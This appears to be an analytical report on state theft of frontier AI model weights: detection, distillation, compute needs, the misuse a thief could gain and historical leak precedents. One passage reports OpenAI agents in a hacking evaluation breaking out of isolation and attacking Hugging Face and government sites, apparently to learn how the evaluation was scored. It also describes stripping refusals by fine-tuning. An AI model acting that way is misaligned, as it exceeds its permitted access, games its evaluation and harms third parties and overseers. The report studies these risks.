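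While working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Only the espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of that proof but let the theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

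The timing of the evidence may have mattered. In late 2023, months after the uploads, Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and said he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* quotes Chhabria calling it a "real stretch" to find that Ding already meant to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded files that spring.

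Prosecutors had a named suspect, the stolen files and his business plans, and they still could not convince the judge that the theft was tied to a state. After a break-in from abroad, a developer would usually have much less evidence. But criminal courts require a very high standard of proof, and an intelligence agency may reasonably blame a state on evidence that would not convict anyone.

Ding was not a skilled spy either. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google eventually detected it, but in December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads, Ding still worked there and downloaded the files to his own computer. A terabyte of weights would be harder to remove unnoticed than a few thousand pages, but a professional would probably make fewer mistakes.

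### What silence is worth

The public learns of a theft only if someone notices it and someone reveals it. Theft of a file is hard to notice because the original stays in place. RAND says that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, usually state-backed intruders who stay inside a network) go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore warns that counting only detected operations will systematically underestimate how often advanced methods are used and how well they work.

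A company that notices a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its 2023 break-in. California's incident rule would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury. An intelligence agency that discovers the theft may also stay silent to avoid revealing how it found out.

Bayes' rule shows how much the absence of a known theft should change someone's mind. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the public record, that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Let *h* be the probability that such a theft would still be secret today. If no theft has become public, the probability that one happened is

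*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + 1 − *p*).

The table gives the result for some illustrative values.

| Probability of a theft before considering the record | If 10% of thefts stay secret | If 50% stay secret | If 90% stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |

If almost every theft became public, a lack of reported thefts would be excellent evidence that none had happened, and someone who initially put the chance of theft at 30% should lower it to 4%. If nine in ten thefts stayed secret, the same person should lower it only to 28%, and people who started with different estimates would still disagree almost as much after looking at the record.

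The last column is probably closest to what RAND's experts described, but they were talking about state attacks in general. The true figure for weights could be higher, because the experts could count only detected attacks. It could also be lower, because AI companies have many employees who talk to journalists and the theft of a famous model would be a bigger story than most break-ins.

Secrets also come out over time. Suppose that every year 20% of the thefts that are still secret become public. After three years about half would still be secret (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but after six months almost 90% would be. The lack of a known theft is therefore better evidence that the models of 2023 were not stolen than that those of 2026 were not. But states had less reason to steal the older models. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4 would be little use to China, so the lack of a known theft may partly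 reflect a lack of interest that will not last.

SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks state hackers, said in February that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups. It had seen more attempts to copy models' abilities through their answers. Because the group was looking for direct attacks, its failure to find any is evidence that they were uncommon, at least where Google could see. But such a team is most likely to miss the best state operations.

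The companies may know more than they have published. Alper reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Full answers would show whether the companies had kept any thefts secret, but would not reveal thefts they had missed. Governments may also know more than they have published. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) joint report on Chinese AI models, published in November, has a classified annex.

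### Whether a stolen model would give itself away

A better reason than the lack of news to doubt that a theft has happened is that a state that steals a frontier model presumably wants to use it, and using it may reveal the theft. For example, a Chinese company might suddenly sell a model as good as the best American one, or a state's hackers might improve faster than they could with the state's own models.

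These signs would be hard to interpret, because Chinese companies also make progress by themselves. If a new Chinese model answered questions very much like Claude, that would not prove much either. It might have picked up Claude's habits through distillation, which means being trained on Claude's answers.

Distillation is also the best public evidence that some companies do not have stolen weights. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A company that had the weights could generate the same answers on its own machines, without disguising its accounts or risking bans.

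Distillation on this scale is fairly strong evidence that the companies lack the weights, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state lacks them. Suppose that a company with the weights had a 20% chance of distilling on this scale, while a company without them had a 90% chance. Someone who had thought it 30% likely that the company had the weights should then lower that estimate to about 9%. But an intelligence service might keep the weights to itself, since sharing them with more companies would make discovery more likely. If there were a 70% chance that the companies would go on distilling even when the state had a copy, the probability that it had one would fall only from 30% to 25%.

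The distillation is therefore evidence mainly against the kind of theft that Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 worry about most, in which China uses a stolen model to speed up its AI industry. The American agencies think that the Chinese government probably knows about the distillation. If it had the weights and wanted its companies to catch up quickly, it could give them the weights. A secret copy for espionage or weapons research would need far fewer users, and Chinese companies might never hear of it.

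The inference is also weaker because a state might have stolen an older but still dangerous model, while the companies distil newer ones it has not managed to steal.

The behaviour of state-linked hackers provides similar evidence. Some groups use the developers' hosted models, which lets the developers watch at least part of their work. A group with its own copy of the same model would have little reason to allow that. But states have many hacking teams, and an intelligence service that had stolen a model would be unlikely to share such a closely kept secret with all of them.

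Hackers also have cheaper ways to get AI help than stealing weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, says criminals sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise to replace an account for free if the developer blocks it. Such access is useful for ordinary crime, but the buyer still has to get past the model's filters.

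Other hackers avoid the developers by breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own models there. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that one such case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. An open-weight model would be enough for this, so the case does not suggest that weights were stolen. A state would also be foolish to leave a stolen frontier model on a server whose owner might find it. But the case shows that some state hackers already use AI where no developer can monitor them, so outsiders might find it very hard to tell if they switched from an open-weight model to a stolen one.

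### AI in attack and defence

Most of the evidence about how often states succeed comes from operations in which people did nearly all the work, but AI is changing how much of the work people do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a test in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, but it matters more that a model could finish at all. At the April success rate, an attacker would need between three and four attempts on average, provided the failures didn't alert anyone.

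The test used a simulated network, not an AI company with a good security team, so it does not show that Mythos could steal a frontier model. The result is more worrying for theft carried out entirely through software, because being able to finish this kind of attack does not help much with bribing an employee or tampering with a hardware delivery.

AI may also blur RAND's classes of attacker. If a model can do much of the specialists' work, ten criminals might manage what used to require a hundred state employees, and a state could run more of the operations it now has to ration. RAND's 2024 scores would then be too low for every class, and a developer that had reached SL3 or SL4 might stop fewer attackers than it expected.

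So far, the reported uses by states are more modest. In February, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described state-backed attackers using AI to study targets faster, write more convincing deceptive emails and help develop malicious software. These steps were already part of intrusions, and AI makes them easier. That may still matter for weight theft, because it lets a state investigate and approach more employees.

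From 11 to 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and no state was involved. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

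Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية* reports that OpenAI did not notice the activity at first and took weeks to bring it under control. OpenAI would not necessarily miss a thief as well, because a company may watch the systems that hold its weights more closely than those that run its evaluations. But a careful spy would try to be much harder to notice than hundreds of agents attacking another company.

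Outsiders found some of the later incidents. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that searches the internet for signs of abnormal AI behaviour, spotted attacks by OpenAI's agents on government websites, and that OpenAI then confirmed them. Transluce could detect the attacks because the agents left traces on other people's systems. Someone copying weights would leave most traces inside the developer's network or a cloud provider's, where a nonprofit cannot look.

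Defenders can use AI as well. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. A developer can also have a model search its software for flaws before an attacker finds them, or read far more network logs than its staff could. If developers caught most thefts this way and disclosed them, years without a reported theft would be much stronger evidence that none had happened.

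Hultquist thinks that now is the best time for hackers to slip unnoticed into companies' accounts and servers, because businesses are only beginning to work out how much they will use AI. A company will have trouble recognising a thief's use until it knows what its own normal use looks like.

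## What a state could do with stolen weights, and who else could get them

Running stolen weights takes chips, software and people who can make them work together. States differ greatly in how much they have of each, and a shortage of any of them limits what a state can do with the model. The same limits apply to anyone else who gets a copy that the thief lost or passed on.

### What a thief needs besides the weights

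The architecture is probably the easiest part to get. As RAND points out, an engineer can memorize it, and many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights.

Good software for running open-weight models is free, but a thief would have to adapt it to a model that the software's programmers had never seen. This is hardest for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, describes running agents as a problem that spans a whole system of machines, because operators have to keep moving each agent's working memory to wherever it is needed. An intelligence service can do this badly enough to waste half its chips and still get its answers, though a company that inefficient would lose money.

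China has engineers who already run very large models for millions of users, but its chips are a bigger obstacle to running a stolen American model. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, so moving a stolen model onto them could take a lot of work. But a Chinese agency might be able to use American chips instead. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found restricted chips hidden inside multimillion-dollar contracts, and most of the institutions buying them had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

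### How many copies a state could run

The number of tasks the model can work on at once matters more than the number of copies of the file, since one copy loaded into memory can serve hundreds of users. Companies do not publish the size of their best models, so an estimate has to start from an open model.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, whose weights take up about 500 gigabytes in compressed form. Epoch AI assumes that it runs on Nvidia's racks of 72 connected chips. About 48,000 of these racks had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that together they could produce 500 million tokens a second on long agent tasks. If each agent produces 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users would accept, one rack can run

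500,000,000 / 48,000 / 35 ≈ 300 agents.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's chips are together as fast as 2.8 million Nvidia H100s (the median, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million). Chinese companies rent about 1 million of those 2.8 million abroad. Rented chips are a poor place for a secret copy because somebody else controls them, which leaves about 1.8 million in China. A 72-chip rack is as fast as about 180 H100s, so 1% of the chips in China would equal 100 racks and could run about 30,000 agents.

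A closed frontier model may need much more computing power than Kimi. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open ones. The last column of this table therefore assumes a model that needs ten times as much computing power as Kimi.

| Who holds the copy | Chips, in H100-equivalents | Agents at once, if the model is like Kimi K2.6 | Agents at once, if it is ten times as demanding |
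|---|---|---|---|
| China, using every chip in the country | 1.8 million | 3 million | 300,000 |
| China, using 1% of them | 18,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| A small sanctioned state with 1,000 smuggled chips | 1,000 | 1,700 | 170 |
| A group with one eight-chip server | 8 | About 13 | Probably none, because the weights would not fit in memory |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, especially for Chinese chips with slower memory. Estimates of China's total supply of AI chips also differ. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, a wider gap than ChinaTalk's estimate suggests.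 But even if China had half as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates, it could run thousands of agents without taking much computing power from its companies.

The 1,000 chips in the third row are my assumption, because nobody has published a reliable count for a country like North Korea. One unnamed source told Daily NK, a news outlet with sources inside the country, that agencies in charge of hacking and military research order top-end chips, which traders smuggle in through China. At $30,000 each, 1,000 chips would cost $30 million. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, so the country could probably afford them. It might have more trouble finding engineers to keep them running.

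A shortage of chips limits a small state much more than it limits China, but either could still use a stolen model. A weapons laboratory might need only enough chips to run a few dozen AI agents, while hacking thousands of targets at once or reading a whole population's messages takes far more.

### Why refusals do not bind the thief, and how a copy ages

Ladish's group showed with Llama 2 that someone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. This works because the weights that produce refusals also produce the model's other behavior, and further training on examples in which it complies can change them.

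Developers also make versions of their own models that rarely refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards against harmful requests, which the company used to measure how much the model could help someone make a weapon. A thief who stole this version could skip most of the work of removing safeguards. On a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, it still showed signs of considering a refusal or did worse than it could. Removing this behavior entirely may take some effort, but Anthropic doubts that it much affected the company's results.

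OpenAI's improvements to GPT-6 Astra's refusals matter a great deal for customers, but they too would be of little use after a theft, because a thief could undo them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Age limits the usefulness of a stolen copy more than the model's refusals do. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Someone who stole Mythos 5 on the day it was released would have been one version behind after 84 days and two behind after 153.

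How long a stolen model stays dangerous depends on how it is used. In hacking, defenders can use a newer model to find and fix many of the flaws the stolen one would find, although hospitals and small utilities often install fixes late. In biology, a stolen model stays dangerous for longer because vaccines take time to develop and manufacture.

The thief can also train the stolen model further so that it becomes outdated more slowly. If the model is good at hacking, the thief might use it to steal its successor's weights.

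### What the state gains

A hosted model could give a state much of the same help, if the state could get past the controls, but the state's questions would pass through an American company's computers. With its own copy, a state could train the model on classified files, run it on networks with no outside connection, and ask about its own weapons or its next targets without revealing the questions to the company.

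#### Weapons research

The most relevant evidence on weapons comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

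Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is compatible with its judgement on CB-2, because a model that can't replace a world-class expert may still speed up a team that has one. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons, which include state weapons programmes, and could materially raise their chance of success.

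An Anthropic exercise gives an idea of the size of the effect. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than any of the specialist teams. Outside graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

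Six teams are too few to show that the model removes the advantage of specialist knowledge. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the estimate of the time saved relies on the graders' judgement because no team worked without the model. But the result suggests that a state with competent scientists could use a model to make up for some of the specialists it lacks.

In a separate chemistry trial, people with the model did significantly better than people with only the internet. The model also made arithmetic mistakes and presented invented numbers as confidently as those it had found. Anthropic observed that users with more expertise got more out of the model. This is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's assumption that low- and medium-resourced actors would gain most from help with such weapons. An expert can spot the model's mistakes, and a state can test the model's suggestions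 in a laboratory. Relative to what each could do alone, a novice might gain more than an expert team and still fail, while the team's smaller gain might result in a working weapon.

A state might also value the secrecy that comes with a smaller team. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its illegal biological weapons programme. If a model could do part of the work, a modern programme might need fewer people, so fewer people could defect or reveal it.

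Anthropic says a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. In June it did not think such states were prioritising these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Outsiders cannot check the first judgement. The second is only partly reassuring, because the other models might be just as exposed.

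#### Cyberattack

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, meaning that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the system. These were OpenAI's own tests, and its launch decision depended on the results, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to restrict its product.

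Major states already employ people who can do this work, but their best hackers are scarce. A model that worked without supervision would let a state attack many more targets. A small state would gain more relative to its own abilities, since it might never have had such hackers.

Cyberattacks are harder to make catastrophic than biological attacks, because most victims can restore their systems in days or weeks and a hacked computer does not infect people. A state could still do catastrophic damage by disabling electricity, water and hospitals across a large country at once, especially during a war, when there might be nobody free to repair them. The threat of retaliation would probably deter this in peacetime.

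#### Repression at home

China already relies on AI chips to surveil religious and ethnic minorities and political dissidents, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). A language model could detect what cameras and keyword filters miss, such as a joke about a leader or a hint that friends are planning a protest.

The computing power needed is surprisingly small. With short requests, Epoch AI estimates that one rack can produce about 400,000 output tokens a second while running Kimi K2.6. That is enough to read 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words) and write a 1,000-token report 400 times a second, or about 35 million times a day. To do this once a day for a billion people, a government would need

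1,000,000,000 / 35,000,000 ≈ 29 racks.

A government that wanted a model to monitor people's messages could already use Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It would still need to collect the messages and employ police to act on the model's reports. A stolen frontier model might misunderstand fewer messages, but that would hardly determine whether the country became a police state.

Of these uses, weapons research is the most likely to lead to the sudden mass deaths that people usually mean by catastrophic misuse. A state could cause such deaths by accident, and threats of retaliation cannot prevent accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but an engineered virus might. Repression could also become catastrophic, though more slowly, if it helped a dictatorship last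 indefinitely, but an American company's rules about who may open an account were never likely to stop that.

### Which actors matter

States would use a stolen model in very different ways, and some of the people who work for them are not officials. This table compares them with the groups that Greenblatt's monitoring was designed to catch.

| | Can they steal the weights? | What do they gain? | Can others deter them? | Did access controls aim to exclude them? |
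|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major states | Probably, with a high-priority operation | Speed, secrecy and more work from their existing experts | Usually, if the victim can identify the attacker | Yes, under regional bans; no, in Greenblatt's argument |
| Small sanctioned states | Perhaps, from a poorly protected developer | A lot compared with their own abilities, though they have few chips | Less reliably, since they have less trade to lose, but their rulers still want to survive | Yes |
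| State proxies, such as hired hackers and militias | Some hackers can; militias probably cannot | Whatever their sponsor gives them or fails to take back | Mainly through the sponsor, if others can prove the connection | Yes, where the developer can recognise them |
| Non-state groups | Skilled criminals perhaps; terrorists hardly | Missing expertise, but not a laboratory or materials | Criminals to some extent; terrorists hardly at all | Yes, they were the main target |

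If retaliation deters major states, they may be the wrong actors to worry about, but the table shows why others could still be a concern. North Korea has good hackers and has sold missiles to other governments. It would probably not want to start a war it would lose, but it might sell a copy of a model or use one for attacks it expected nobody to trace.

Stolen weights are harder to contain when a government uses proxies to steal them, because it may not fully control those hackers. In 2019 the security company FireEye described a Chinese group, APT41, whose members spied for the state and also attacked video game companies for their own profit. If a group like that stole a model on government orders, one of its members could keep a copy.

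Terrorist groups are bad at stealing weights, so if they ever get a stolen frontier model, someone else will probably have stolen it first. They would need very little computing power to use it. Thirteen agents running on one server could give a small group more help than it had time to use. The server would cost a few hundred thousand dollars to buy and much less to rent. A much larger model would need several servers, which a rich group could still afford.

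### The leaked NSA tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established who they were. On 14 April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

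Four weeks later, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. In June, Russian military intelligence used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and destroyed data at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the damage at $10 billion.

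The NSA is one of the most capable intelligence agencies in the world and had every reason to guard these tools, but it still lost them. That is good evidence that a strong interest in secrecy is not enough to prevent a leak or theft. A state that stole a model would face the same danger from its own employees and from other states' spies, because its copy would be valuable to every government that didn't have one.

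The people who used the tools are less like the terrorists in the access-control argument, because both attacks came from governments. Criminals used EternalBlue too, but states did the worst damage by letting a program spread further than they could control.

The comparison partly fails because the NSA's tools were small programs that ran on an ordinary computer, while a stolen frontier model needs expensive chips, so fewer people could use it on the day it leaked. However, Microsoft could patch the flaw behind EternalBlue, and everyone who installed the patch was safe from it. Defenders can patch the flaws that a leaked model finds, but they cannot stop it from finding others. Software patches also cannot protect against some of the dangers a model creates, such as help with a pathogen.

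The Shadow Brokers' choice to publish also matters. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. A government that had stolen the model for its own advantage would normally not want this, since publication would give the model to its enemies and might reveal the theft. But a disgruntled employee or a rival agency trying to embarrass the thief might want it.

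Another case involving the same NSA tools gives only limited support to the idea that states guard what they take. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had used some of the tools from March 2016, more than a year before the EternalBlue release. The group had apparently captured or copied them after seeing the NSA use them. It used them against a few targets and did not publish them; the public release came from another source. The group's known activity stopped in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its versions, with different malware, until at least September 2018. One possible explanation, Symantec suggested, is that the group had passed them to an associated group.

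### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium used in bombs, and information about their parts suppliers. Pakistan built a uranium enrichment programme on those designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

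In this case, the stolen technology did spread. Beginning in the late 1980s, Khan and his network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a weapon design. Western governments exposed the network after intercepting a shipment to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. People still disagree about how much Pakistan's leaders knew.

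If someone in the country that stole the weights spread them deliberately, the case would resemble Khan's more than the NSA leak. Khan's case also shows that a state's interests can differ from those of the people it trusts. Pakistan gained security from having a bomb that most countries lacked, while Khan and his partners made money by selling others the means to build one. A state would need engineers to run a stolen model, and any engineer with access to the weights could have a similar incentive to sell them.

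Selling weights would be far easier than selling centrifuge technology, as Khan did. His buyers needed thousands of precisely made parts and years of practice in addition to a design. Libya had received many parts by 2003 but was still far from having a bomb. A buyer of weights who had the chips could run the model within days. The seller could hand over the weights on a hard drive, so there would be no shipload of machinery to intercept, as there was in 2003.

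In one way, though, a stolen model is less dangerous than a centrifuge design, because it loses its value sooner. The design was useful for decades, and Iran still used machines descended from it long after Khan's arrest. About twelve years passed between his return to Pakistan and the first known deals with Iran, and nobody would pay for a language model stolen twelve years earlier. A seller would have to find a customer while the model was still better than those people could download for free.

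Khan's known customers were also governments. In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists from outside his network met Osama bin Laden, but there is no evidence that bin Laden got a weapon or the means to make one. Khan may have had no known terrorist customers partly because terrorists could not have used centrifuge designs. They could use a model, so his record does not reassure me much about stolen weights.

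### How long a state would have to guard its copy

A state has a strong interest in keeping stolen weights to itself. Unlike the developer, it has no customers to serve, so it could keep the model on an isolated network in a single building. That would suit a weapons programme with a few dozen users, but a government that wanted to speed up its whole AI industry would have to share the model with companies whose security might be no better than the original developer's.

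The number of states holding copies matters as well, and so does the time for which they have to guard them. Suppose that each copy had a 5% chance of escaping in any year. If one state held the model for six months, the chance of escape would be about 2.5%. If three states held it for two years, and the risks were independent, the chance would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Nobody knows the true annual figure, and two precedents are too few to estimate it. Both are also famous because the secrets escaped, so they can't be used to tell how often states manage to keep what they steal. But the calculation shows that a careful state might well contain its copy for a few months, while several careless ones probably could not do so for years. An escape after the first few months would add to the danger only if the terrorists who received the copy could not already download a model about as good.

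## What theft adds when open models are months behind

If a state steals a model this autumn and anyone can download an equally good one by next spring, the theft has brought a danger forward by about six months rather than created it. How much harm a theft adds depends on what the thief, or whoever gets its copy, could have had without the theft.

China could download an open-weight model, distil a closed one through its developer's API, or build its own. Distilling and building both require engineers and many chips, so a small sanctioned state would find them much harder than China would, and a terrorist group could realistically only download an open-weight model.

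A downloaded open model has most of the practical advantages of a stolen one, because both run outside any developer's control. A model is worth stealing only while it is more capable than the open ones.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner level to work for someone with ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times through simulated attacks on company networks, including the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed. It then matched open models with closed models that had similar scores and counted the months between their release dates.

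Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it stalled at step 11, no further than a model almost seven months older. AISI put the lag for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

The upper figure is slightly too favorable to DeepSeek. On the 32-step attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking of its time. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adapt its tests to get the most out of them.

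Most other measurements fall within or close to the same range. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking, but about six months behind overall. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall, using some tests that are not public, according to text reproduced in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability since January 2026 at only about four months.

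GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August, is the strongest open-weight model at hacking so far. CAISI estimates that it is about four months behind closed models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But Epoch AI's Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

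| Open-weight model | Ability | Who measured it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | AISI | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Overall | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | AISI | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 |
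| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 |

These averages can hide large differences between abilities. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, published in July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. Tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that month supported him. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

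Two months later, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because it could build such exploits, and less than five months later anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at it. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in portraying open models as dangerous. But CAISI, which does not sell models, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

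GLM-5.3 is further behind at carrying out whole attacks. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. A state that wants a model to run entire operations would therefore gain more from stealing Astra than a state that only needs help writing exploits.

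The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which measured how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete half the time. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. So if a state stole one of the best closed models when it could handle three-hour tasks, the best open models could already handle tasks of about an hour and a half.

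All the specialised tests in the table are about hacking, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. Open models' lag in helping someone make a pathogen could be shorter than the four to seven months found for hacking, or much longer, and it matters more for catastrophic misuse than the hacking lag does.

### What distillation copies

Distillation is one reason the lags are short. Distillers try to record a model's reasoning as well as its answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns dating back to at least late 2024 and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly buy access through resellers that disguise where the requests come from.

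If the agencies are right, this can take less than two months. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

The agencies were careless with some details, and at least one of their dates or attributions must be wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, about seven months after the first version of R1 came out.

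American developers have made similar accusations. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, and it has since reported campaigns by seven. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic also says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and that a core group of them had links to Moonshot.

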